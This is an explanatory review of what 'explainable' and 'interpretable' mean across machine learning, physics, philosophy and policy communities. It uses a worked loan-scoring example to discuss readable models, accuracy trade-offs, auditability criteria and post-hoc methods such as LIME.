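# What "explainable" means in machine learning, and how explanation metrics are tied to a model's inputs and outputs

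## How the meaning of "explainable" differs between research communities

Machine learning is the practice of fitting functions to data. For example, a bank that wants to know which applicants will repay a loan can fit a model to records of past loans. The model is a function f that turns an input (facts about an applicant) into an output (lend or refuse). Most models also give a score s(x), such as the estimated probability that applicant x will repay. People who build, use or regulate such models often want them to be "explainable". Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, trace this wish back to at least the 1990s, or to the 1970s if one counts expert systems. Researchers still do not agree on what "explainable" means.

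An explanation of a model is a claim about the model, an account of why f gives the outputs it gives. Take an invented lender whose model uses only two facts: L, the number of recent late payments, and D, the ratio of debt to income. The score is

s = 0.90 − 0.05·L − 0.40·D

and the bank lends at 0.65 or above. An applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.5 scores 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the bank refuses her. Why? "Because of the late payments" is true in the sense that a clean record would have lifted her to 0.70. "Because of her debts" is true in the same sense, since halving the ratio to 0.25 also gives 0.70. Anyone who holds the formula can check both claims. The formula does not settle which of them is *the* reason.

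Both of those claims are local explanations, because they concern one applicant. "Each late payment subtracts 0.05, whoever the applicant is" is a global explanation, because it holds for every input. With a formula this simple, all the local explanations follow from the global one, but this is not true of most models. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input, h(x) = |x|. "The output equals the input" is a complete and correct explanation for positive inputs but false for negative ones. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, has the same worry about saliency maps, which highlight the pixels on which an image classifier's output most depends. He warns that changing a single pixel may make the map look very different.

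The lender's formula also serves as its own explanation. In the plainest use of the word, a model is interpretable when a person can directly follow how it gets from input to output. Nobody could follow a neural network's long chain of weighted sums and non-linear steps that way, so a lender using one would need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for the finished model. Lipton frames the two approaches as questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?" He points out that people are explainable only in the post-hoc sense, since how they decide may be quite distinct from how they explain themselves.

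Now suppose the bank's letter gives "too short an employment history" as the reason. The applicant may well find this convincing, but the formula has no term for employment, so the letter is false about the model. Researchers in language processing distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's own behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), argue that researchers should define faithfulness explicitly and evaluate it separately from plausibility. They also want a graded measure, because a yes-or-no standard is nearly impossible to satisfy and a critic can almost always find a counterexample. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is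 faithful, and whether or not the model was right. Lipton warns that someone who tunes explanations to satisfy their audience may end up with misleading ones that sound good. He compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

An explanation can be faithful even if the model reasons badly. Camburu's definition, which appears in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), distinguishes an accurate description of how the model decides from a sound argument about the task. If a model rejects applicants because of the font on their application forms, the faithful explanation is that it rejected them because of the font, even though that is a bad reason.

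American credit law relies on this distinction. Regulation B, as quoted in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), requires creditors to give the principal reasons for a refusal and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The words "actually considered" in effect require explanations to be faithful. Creditors must also select the principal reasons from among the true ones, which is a further problem, as the two-term formula shows.

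### Counting the word

In his paper, Lipton objected that machine learning conferences kept publishing papers that used the term "interpretability" in a quasi-mathematical way, even though it "holds no agreed upon meaning". He concluded that the term covers several distinct ideas, and asked anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to define the term first.

A year later, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, tried to quantify the complaint. They searched for substrings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh" in conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in four fields: neural networks and machine learning (NIPS), language processing (ACL), computer vision (ICCV and ECCV) and cognitive science (COGSCI). They normalised the counts so that years and conferences were comparable. For each field, they then made a word cloud of the words that appeared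 unusually often within a 20-word window of a match.

Cognitive scientists used words related to explanation far more than researchers in the other three fields did. In their papers, these words appeared near "participant", "task" and "effect", while in the other fields they appeared near words about models and data. In ACL papers, they tended to appear near "features", "examples" and "words", which Doran and colleagues read as an interest in using examples to show why a system made a decision. At NIPS, the nearby words were "methods", "algorithms" and "results", which suggested to them that researchers there wanted to explain how neural systems turn inputs into outputs. The vision papers fell somewhere between the two, with words about images and objects as well as about how algorithms use them. Usage changed little over time, apart from some emphasis at NIPS in 2008 and a slight rise there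 in 2016.

Doran and colleagues themselves call this search shallow, and it can prove very little. A substring count does not distinguish "we explain the model's prediction" from "we explain our notation in the appendix". The string "compreh" also matches "comprehensive experiments", and in a language-processing paper "interpret" may well concern the meaning of a sentence. The results are a frequency plot and some word clouds, with no significance test and no hand-read sample of the matches. The paper also describes its corpus inconsistently, as paper titles in the abstract and as proceedings in the body. Doran and colleagues acknowledge that the count for cognitive science may be high simply because cognitive scientists try to explain the mind. The study is therefore fair evidence that the word appears near different words in different fields, but weak evidence about what people in those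 fields would accept as an explanation.

It also stops just before interest in techniques for explaining AI models spread through the research community. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counted publications in the Scopus database and found that this spread began only in 2017.

The 2017 paper's four notions are more durable than its counts, and they hold up without strictly following from them. A system is *opaque* when its user cannot see how it maps inputs to outputs. Even a simple system can be opaque if its workings are secret, as the lender's two-term formula is to an applicant if the bank will not show it to her. A system is *interpretable* when the user can study and understand the mathematics of the mapping, as when an analyst compares the weights in a regression. A *comprehensible* system emits symbols along with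 its output, usually words or pictures, and leaves the user to work out how they connect the input to the result. Comprehensibility therefore comes in degrees and depends on what the user already knows. A system can be both opaque and comprehensible.

Doran and colleagues use a doctor to illustrate the difference between comprehensible and interpretable systems. The doctor behaves like a comprehensible system when she gives a patient a few high-level indicators from the tests without saying how the tests work. She can be interpretable to her colleagues because she can outline the technical reasoning that leads from the symptoms and results to the diagnosis.

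Both arrangements leave the last step to a human, and two analysts with different background knowledge may draw different explanations from the same weights or symbols. The fourth notion, the *truly explainable* system, would avoid this by combining its symbols with domain knowledge to produce a complete line of reasoning without human post-processing. This was a proposal, and no such system was built. The definition of comprehensibility also does not require the emitted symbols to reflect the computation that produced the output, a problem the paper leaves open. A reasoning engine that relies on those symbols could therefore construct a valid argument for refusing the loan even if the scoring function never used that argument.

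### The same words with opposite meanings

More recent evidence suggests that the split remains. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of explaining language-processing systems, between December 2023 and September 2024, and asked them to define the two main terms. Ten tied "interpretability" to the model itself, including its internals, independent of any particular output. Ten tied "explainability" to an output or decision, "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", as one put it. Seven thought the two words interchangeable, including at least two of those who tied interpretability to the model itself.

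Dhaini and colleagues found that practitioners used a simpler and more consistent vocabulary than researchers did. The sample was small and hardly random. The team wrote to 94 experts, 14 were interested, and a referral supplied the fifteenth. The paper counts ten of the 15 as industry people in one place and nine in another. The interviewers warn against generalising from the percentages, so the results are best taken as a hint about usage.

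Physicists have distinguished interpretability from explainability in another way. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a June 2026 review by Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, defines a model as any fixed function f_θ(x) that yields a prediction from a measurement x, given parameters θ. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity and a neural network are both models, though they differ in size and form. The review defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate how a model works inside and how it reaches its output, and explainability as the ability to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge of the domain. Newton's law is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, because interpretability depends on the form of the function, not on whether it matches the world.

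Gambhir and colleagues consider the four combinations of these two properties. Newtonian gravity is both interpretable and explainable. The filters that an image network learns are often interpretable but not explainable, because people can look at them and describe them, but it is hard to say which physical quantity they correspond to. Proprietary language models are neither, because users cannot access their internals. They regard the last combination, explainable but not interpretable, as generally empty, because a scientist must find some component or behaviour of the model before connecting it with anything known.

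This conflicts indirectly with what most of the interviewees said. They used "explainability" for something that requires no knowledge of a model's internals, whereas the physicists count an approximate account of how outputs depend on inputs as interpretability. A list of the words that most influenced a classifier's decision would therefore be an explanation to the interviewees, but only an interpretation to the physicists until someone connected it to theory.

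Broniatowski goes further and reverses the usual definitions. Writing for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and drawing on experimental psychology, he defines an *explanation* as a description of the mechanism that led to an output, and an *interpretation* as what the output means to a person in context, given that person's goals and values. His example is the warning light on a dashboard. The explanation is that the car's internal programming detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Ten of the 15 interviewees used "interpretability" to mean something close to what Broniatowski calls explanation. NIST has also adopted his usage in its official guidance. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that the agency is now revising, explainability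 concerns "how" a system reached a decision and interpretability concerns "why", including what the decision means to the user.

Cynthia Rudin, whom Broniatowski quotes, reserves "interpretable" for a model whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the domain. She uses "explainable" for a black box with a second, post-hoc model attached. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer as it stands. They treat explainability as active, meaning the details or reasons a model produces to make its functioning clear to a given audience.

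| Whose usage | The lender's model is "interpretable" if | The lender's model is "explainable" if |
|---|---|---|
| Most interviewees of Dhaini and colleagues | someone understands the formula and its weights | the applicant learns why this application failed |
| Rudin | the bank restricted the formula to a usable form from the start | a second model, made afterwards, accounts for a black box |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | the formula makes sense to an observer as it stands | it comes with reasons that a given audience finds clear |
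| Broniatowski | the applicant grasps what a score of 0.60 means for her plans | an engineer can trace how 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.20 came out |
| Gambhir and colleagues | someone can read off how the score depends on L and D | someone can connect those weights with what economists know about default |

Sokol and Flach collected definitions from across the literature and list 17 terms in common use, from "intelligibility" to "sensemaking". They found that some authors define these terms circularly, saying that something is explainable when we can interpret it, and that interpretable systems are explainable if humans can understand their operations. Sokol and Flach propose defining explainability as insights that lead to understanding. By that definition, a very deep decision tree can be fully transparent without being explainable, because people can see every branch but can't understand the whole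 tree.

### What each community wants explained

Some of the disagreement over what "explainable" means comes from careless usage, which a standards committee could fix. But much of it would remain even with perfect definitions, because the communities are explaining different things to different people for different purposes.

Research communities differ first in what they want to explain. A physicist fits a model to learn about galaxies or colliding particles, so an account that stops at the model's weights leaves out what she wants to learn. A machine learning engineer often wants to explain only the model, so an account of its weights may be enough. Cognitive scientists were explaining human participants before they were asked to explain neural networks.

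Explanations of the same object can differ in audience and purpose. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023), a review of policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK, describes how machine learning researchers have concentrated on methods that make the step from input to output less opaque, while researchers in human-computer interaction have asked what makes an explanation good for the person receiving it. A person subject to a decision may need grounds to contest it or a way to change the outcome, while a developer wants to find the bug and an auditor wants to know whether the system is ready for use. Policy-makers have added another meaning. In its 2019 guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI wrote of "explicability", in which it included a system's purpose and design choices as well as the traceability of its decisions.

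Sokol and Flach also use the refused loan as an example: an explanation that justifies the refusal to a lay applicant will look different from one that helps an engineer debug the model. The purposes of explanations can even conflict. Lipton observes that borrowers can improve their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending constant, which doesn't improve their ability to repay. An explanation that tells the applicant exactly which number to change is ideal for her but may make the score less reliable for the bank.

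He also offers a general explanation for why there are so many meanings. Developers train most models to minimise prediction error on held-out data, and people start asking for interpretability when this error doesn't measure something they care about, such as fairness, legality or performance under changed conditions. If he is right, "interpretable" is partly a placeholder for whatever the accuracy figure leaves out, which differs between communities. This seems largely correct, but it fits some communities better than others. The physicists' demand for a link to theory is a goal of their science, and no improvement in accuracy would have met it.

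### The philosophers' objection

Erasmus and colleagues think much of this was avoidable. Philosophers of science have developed accounts of explanation since the late 1940s, and in their view the machine learning literature ineffectively "reinvented the wheel". In the traditional accounts, an explanation has a thing to be explained, something that explains it, and a process that connects the two. Erasmus and colleagues apply four of these accounts to a real system, an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density.

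The oldest account, the deductive-nomological one, explains an event by deducing it from a law together with particular facts. For an image classifier, the explanation would list every weight, the network's architecture, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the image goes to the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction. An inductive-statistical explanation would derive the probability that the network is accurate from its training procedure and data. A causal-mechanical explanation would follow the signals from node to node, and the "new mechanists" would describe the entities (nodes and layers) and activities (signalling) that regularly produce the output. All four kinds of explanation are available for any network of this type, whatever its size. If a hundred laws replace a single law that they jointly entail, the deduction is longer but still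 a deduction. However, *understanding* is lost as models grow, because it requires an explanation and also depends on the person who receives it.

For Erasmus and colleagues, the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is a trade-off between accuracy and understandability. They treat interpretation as a way to turn one explanation into another that is easier to understand, for instance by restricting it to one patient or by replacing f with a simpler function that gives similar outputs. For Gambhir and colleagues, by contrast, explanation starts from an interpretation.

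Pragmatists about explanation hold that an account that leaves its audience no wiser, such as a list of every weight in a network, has not explained anything. Erasmus and colleagues reply that one can suit the type of explanation to the context without defining explanation in terms of its audience. They add that accounts of understanding generally treat having an explanation as a necessary condition for understanding. If so, an explanation can exist before anybody understands it, and students often encounter explanations they do not yet understand.

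The reply holds up as a point about terminology, but it is less clear how much it settles. If every network is already explainable, then a regulator, a doctor or a refused applicant who asks for an "explainable" model must want something else. The dispute then continues over who must be able to understand the explanation, and how faithful a simpler explanation must be to the original. Credit law, for example, requires a bank to give the principal reasons for its decision rather than a complete derivation. Still, the distinction between explainable and understandable is useful because it stops people from inferring that a model has no explanation merely because nobody can follow the one it has.

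People who call a model explainable seem to mean one of five things. The first is that a person can read the model itself, as with the lender's formula. The second is that a separate, simpler account reproduces the model's outputs. The third is that one part of the model is readable while the rest, whose form the designers left unrestricted, stays unexplained; statisticians call such models semi-parametric. The fourth is that researchers have identified the computation inside the model. The fifth is that someone who receives the explanation comes to understand the model, which one can find out only by testing people. Each meaning has its own test of a good explanation, and the tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, if the bank replaced its formula with a neural network, it could send the refused applicant a printout of every weight and a two-sentence letter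 about her debts. She could use the letter but not the printout, even though the printout reproduces her score exactly.

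## Models that a person can read directly

A bank that keeps its two-term formula can send applicants a letter that is both accurate and useful to them. The formula is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches the model, and anyone who has the formula can tell when a letter misstates how the bank reached its decision.

The strongest reason to trust only models that people can read, at least where a wrong decision does serious harm, is that an explanation of a black box can be wrong. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, used this to argue against explaining black boxes in areas such as bail, parole and medicine. If the post-hoc model that serves as the explanation matched the black box on every input, a court could use it instead of the black box. If it doesn't match on some inputs, it is wrong about those cases, and a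 defendant can't tell whether her case is one of them. A post-hoc model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes one case in ten.

Even matching the outputs would not be enough, since two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that their model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Her reply does not settle whether COMPAS's results are fair.

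She also objects that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and many may not know that it is left out. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake. *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, a companion piece from 2019, traces the habit of using black boxes to the field's origins in low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising.

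Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" holds for any explanation that stands in for the whole model, but not for every kind of explanation. "Two late payments took 0.10 off your score" is exactly true of the lender's formula without reproducing it, and someone might establish equally narrow truths about a neural network. Whoever makes a narrow claim about a black box has to prove it, whereas the reader of a formula can check the claim herself.

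### Three levels of transparency

Lipton distinguishes the transparency of a whole model, of its parts, and of its training algorithm. Two small models show how these differ. Rudin reproduces one of them, a scoring rule for the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years.

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
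| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets 1 + 1 = 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the facts and the points from data, although the rule looks like one a probation officer could have written.

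The other is an additive model, which allows a curve for each input where a linear model has a fixed weight. Its general form is f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ). The lender might replace its formula with

s = 0.90 − g(L) − 0.40·D

where g is 0 for no late payments, 0.02 for one, 0.10 for two and 0.20 for three or more. The applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.5 still scores 0.60, but most of the damage now comes from her second late payment.

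*Simulatability* means that a person can work through every calculation in a model, using its inputs and parameters, in a reasonable time. Both models meet this standard. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction, which can be small even when the model is large. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves is too large for anyone to hold in mind, but it needs only ten yes-or-no questions to reach a prediction for each applicant.

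*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the additive model, a reader can plot g by itself because the effect of late payments doesn't depend on the applicant's debts. If the bank added a term in L × D, the reader could no longer do this. A rule that adds "variable 14" to "variable 31" is also not decomposable if nobody knows what the variables stand for, even though it is easy to compute.

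*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. RiskSLIM has a different guarantee: it can solve its search problem to optimality or close to it, so an analyst knows that no other rule of that form is much better for the training data.

Later writers changed the scheme. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines algorithmic transparency as understanding the procedure by which a model produces an output, such as giving each new case the label of the most similar known case. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nest the levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is false under Lipton's definitions, as the rule about variables 14 and 31 shows. Lipton's argument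 that linear models are not always more interpretable than deep networks depends on keeping the levels separate. A linear model may need heavily engineered inputs to predict as well as a network, and these make it less decomposable, while a reader can still understand the network's raw inputs.

### What is left to measure

When the explanation is the model, any test of agreement between them comes out at 100% and tells nobody anything. The remaining metrics concern size and effort. Researchers count rules, leaves or non-zero weights, and they can put the count into training. Rudin writes the general problem as choosing the model that minimises

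(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model).

CORELS builds a list of if-then rules by minimising the list's error plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS produced a list of three rules from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. RiskSLIM, which builds scoring systems that assign points to each input, minimises a similar sum. It penalises each non-zero point value instead of each rule, and every point value must be a whole number between −10 and 10.

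These counts measure readability only indirectly. A more direct method is to test whether people can work out a model's output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) scored people's answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. An earlier study that it cites measured how far people's estimates were from the true output. There is no standard protocol for such experiments, and they have problems of their own.

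A reader can also compute an output and still misread the model. Suppose the bank replaces L with two overlapping counts: A, the late payments in the last 12 months, and B, those in the last 24 months. Most applicants with late payments have had all of them in the past year, so for them A = B, and these two formulas give identical scores:

s = 0.90 − 0.05·B − 0.40·D

s = 0.90 + 0.10·A − 0.15·B − 0.40·D

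Training might produce the second formula because it fits a few unusual applicants slightly better. Under this formula, a new late payment lowers the score by 0.05, because it adds one to both A and B. But 0.05 appears nowhere in the formula, and a reader who looks only at the coefficient for recent late payments would conclude that each one *raises* the score by 0.10. To find the true effect, she must know how A and B move together. With 200 overlapping variables from a credit bureau, she would have 19,900 pairs to consider. She could calculate her score and still not know how one more missed payment would change it.

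Lipton gives a related example, in which the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, replies that such fragility concerns how a model relates to the world, and that the trained function is as clear as before. This reply fits the vaccination example, where the sign differs between two separate models. It fits the bank example less well, because someone who reads that one fixed formula line by line misunderstands how it treats real applicants.

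### Whether readability costs accuracy

A hospital that insists on a readable model may harm its patients if that model predicts worse. Lipton warned that the short-term goal of winning doctors' trust with transparent models might conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate between people who expect accuracy to fall as explainability rises and those who think this is uncommon in practice.

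Rudin, who is in the second camp, calls the trade-off a myth for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns. The organisers of FICO's 2018 credit-scoring challenge told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. By her account, readable models predicted default just as well, and an additive model won a prize. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and her team gained more by reading the models and then correcting the data.

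Her comparison of COMPAS with the three-rule list is mainly evidence about secrecy, and only weak evidence about complexity. The two are about equally accurate on the Broward County data, but experts designed COMPAS by hand, and she says herself that it would be interpretable if the company published it. Her other cases come largely from projects she worked on, so they show what a skilled team can achieve with effort.

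She also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. The *Rashomon set* for a dataset contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Because data are finite, this set may be large. If the bank tests a model on 1,000 past loans and it gets 80% right, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the bank has little reason to prefer it to a model that gets 79% right. If the set contains many different models, some are probably close to simple models, which then belong to the set too.

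A large set of models probably contains one that a person could read, but it might not. Even if a readable model exists, it may be hard to find, because searching for the best sparse model is computationally hard. The argument is also weaker where one type of model clearly beats the rest, since the models near the top may then all be of that type.

The same loan records might support two equally accurate rules, one that refuses an applicant for her late payments and another that accepts her. Each rule would be a perfectly faithful explanation of its own decision. Rudin welcomes this variety because it gives experts more freedom to choose a model they find interpretable, but the applicant might reasonably ask why the bank chose the rule that refused her.

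*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of readable models, compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, all of them tables. On the 137 regression tasks, where the output is a quantity, the ranking was consistent, with explainable boosting machines (a kind of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) at the top. Properties of a dataset could predict which method would perform best. On the 79 classification tasks, which are the lender's kind of problem, there was no stable ranking and the same properties gave no useful guidance, so a bank would have to try several methods.

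Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with one another, so their results can't show what a bank would lose by giving up a black box. But they cite a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off. Billa and colleagues also found that methods optimising explicitly for sparsity took significantly longer to train.

The evidence is thinner for images. People can't interpret a sparse set of pixels, so Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with prototypes, for example matching a bird's head to the head of a clay-colored sparrow from the training images. In 2019 she reported that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks of the time from which her colleagues had derived them. They are only partly readable, because a person can follow the final weighted sum of similarities but not the deep network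 that feeds into it.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) state in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that interpretable models now perform comparably to powerful black boxes. But they also say that models which first predict human concepts and then combine them linearly into a label are often weak classifiers. They tested neither claim themselves. There is therefore a good case that readable models perform nearly as well as black boxes on tables with meaningful columns, but this is unproven for raw images and text.

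Rudin has proposed that anyone who introduces a black box for a high-stakes decision should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would avoid the need to settle whether interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes in general. Her stronger proposal would forbid the black box wherever an interpretable model did equally well.

### Making readability testable

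Such a rule needs a way to decide which models count as interpretable. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a criterion that an auditor could check. It represents the model as a graph, with a node for each input, calculation and output. Someone must state a hypothesis about what each part of the graph does and give evidence for it, such as a derivation or the result of removing the part. They must then do the same for each way the parts combine, up to the whole model. A model is inherently explainable if this account covers every node (*structural coverage*) and every combination (*compositional coverage*). A model that fails the criterion may still be explainable.

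They applied it to PREDICT, a heart-disease risk model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. The model has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. Their account contains 12 explanations of single predictors, 4 of groups such as demographics, and 1 of the whole model. One hypothesis is that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%. Because age also interacts with diabetes and blood pressure, this figure strictly applies only to someone without diabetes and with average blood pressure, which is why combinations of predictors need their own explanations.

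In a linear regression with 10,000 features, each coefficient is trivial to explain, and "all 10,000 features add up" is a true account of how they combine. Merry and colleagues concede that this account passes their formal test, but they reject it as vacuous because an explanation must also be understandable to its audience and serve its purpose. Whether it does so is a judgement about readers. They set no upper limit on model size and leave each audience to decide what it accepts.

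They also argue that dense neural networks fail because they have no natural boundaries to suggest where one part ends and another begins. This is stronger than their other argument, that even a small network with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ subsets of connections in which a meaningful part might lie. The count proves little by itself, because a regression with 10,000 features has vastly more subsets and nobody needs to search them.

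Barbiero and colleagues define a model as interpretable *for a given user* if it has four symmetries, meaning properties that must still hold when one translates or compresses the model.

| Symmetry | What it requires | How the lender could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user's own prediction, from inputs translated into her terms, matches the model's translated output | The applicant cannot work out her score |
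| Information invariance | A compressed version of the input keeps everything relevant to the output | The score draws on 200 form fields that nobody can condense |
| Concept-closure invariance | The model's variables mean what the user's words mean | The bank counts a payment as late after one day, the applicant after thirty |
| Structural invariance | The model belongs to a class of functions the user can reason about | The applicant thinks in weighted sums, and the score depends on L × D |

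The first requirement matches the common idea that a user can predict the model's output. Checking this input by input is infeasible, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. The other three requirements are meant to make the check manageable and ensure that the user understands how the model behaves. Together they exclude decision trees that work on individual pixels and models that pass human concepts to an unrestricted neural network. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments, and assumes that the class of functions a user can reason about is already known. An auditor would have to determine that class for each kind of user.

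Both proposals depend on what counts as simple enough for a reader, and Räz argues that there is more than one kind of simplicity. Linear models and small decision trees are highly interpretable, but a small tree need not be linear, smooth, continuous or monotone. People also understand them differently. A reader who knows how a linear model responds to a change at one point knows how it responds everywhere, but she has to learn each branch of a tree separately. A hybrid method called MARS has to penalise both the number of variables and the number of splits, and there is no theory of how to weigh one against the other.

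Räz finds four things that affect how interpretable a model is: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how sharply the output bends as one input changes, and how much the inputs interact. Because a model can gain on one and lose on another, he doubts that anyone can assign it a single degree of interpretability, let alone set a threshold. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that "simple" has no agreed formal meaning, and reply that their framework could include further symmetries. Räz doesn't think the concept is hopeless, since one can say clearly what a reader understands about any particular class of model, but comparing classes is difficult. If the bank replaced its formula with a tree of four leaves, an applicant could get her answer from two questions and no arithmetic, but only the formula would let her work out how much one fewer late payment would help, whatever her starting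 point.

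## Explanations fitted to a finished model

If the bank replaces its formula with a neural network, nobody can read the model any more, but the bank can still run it. An analyst can resubmit the refused applicant's file with one fewer late payment, note the new score, then restore the late payment and lower her debts instead, and repeat this with thousands of variations. Post-hoc methods turn records like these into an explanation. Many of these methods need only the model's outputs, so they work on any model that someone can query, including the most accurate one available and its eventual replacement.

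Explanations fitted to a finished model are claims about its outputs, so other people can check them. If a bank tells an applicant that one fewer late payment would have raised her score by 0.05, an auditor can rerun her file with one fewer late payment and see whether the score rises by that amount.

Post-hoc explanations can also expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so testing on them did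 not reveal the problem.

Rudin's objection that such explanations must be wrong somewhere still applies. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for *local fidelity*, meaning the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the input being explained. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that surrogates need only be "true enough" for someone to use the system successfully. The applicant might reasonably ask how accurate the explanation is in her own case.

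### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Suppose the bank's network happens to compute

f = 2·x₁ + x₂·x₃

where x₁ is the applicant's savings, x₂ her yearly income and x₃ her years in her job, in units that make her file (1, 1, 1). Income times years is roughly what she has earned in the job. Her score is 2 + 1 = 3. The analyst doesn't know the formula, and does the following.

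1. Describe the input as parts that can be present or absent. In a text the parts are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels. Here they are the three facts, and an absent fact counts as zero.
2. Make copies of the input with random parts missing. Three facts allow eight different copies, counting the original.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using πₓ(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ is a width that the analyst chooses.
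5. Fit a linear surrogate g to the weighted records, with at most K non-zero weights.

The whole procedure looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered input, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which parts are present in it. Ω penalises complexity. In this version it is zero if g has at most K weights and infinite otherwise.

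L, the fidelity term, is the only term that includes the model. Without it, a surrogate with every weight at zero would count as a perfect explanation of any decision by any model. LIME's information about the network comes only from the differences f(z) − g(z′) on the copies the analyst ran. A second network with the same outputs on those copies would therefore get the same explanation, even if it worked differently inside.

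Suppose the analyst runs all eight copies once, sets K to 3 and chooses σ so that the weight falls to a quarter with each missing part. The best surrogate is then

g = −0.64 + 2·z₁ + 0.8·z₂ + 0.8·z₃

The surrogate is off by 0.04 when income and years are both present, by 0.16 when one is missing and by 0.64 when both are missing. No weighted sum can reproduce a product exactly, so the surrogate is most accurate on the copies with the most weight. If the analyst gives all eight copies equal weight, the surrogate's weights on income and years drop to 0.5. If σ shrinks towards zero, they rise towards 1, and nothing about the network determines which σ is right.

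Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an analyst can use the same copies to estimate how faithful the surrogate is, and show the user that estimate. They also warn that a model may be too non-linear for any linear surrogate, even close to the input, and that the chosen parts may be unable to explain the prediction. For example, a list of present and absent patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro".

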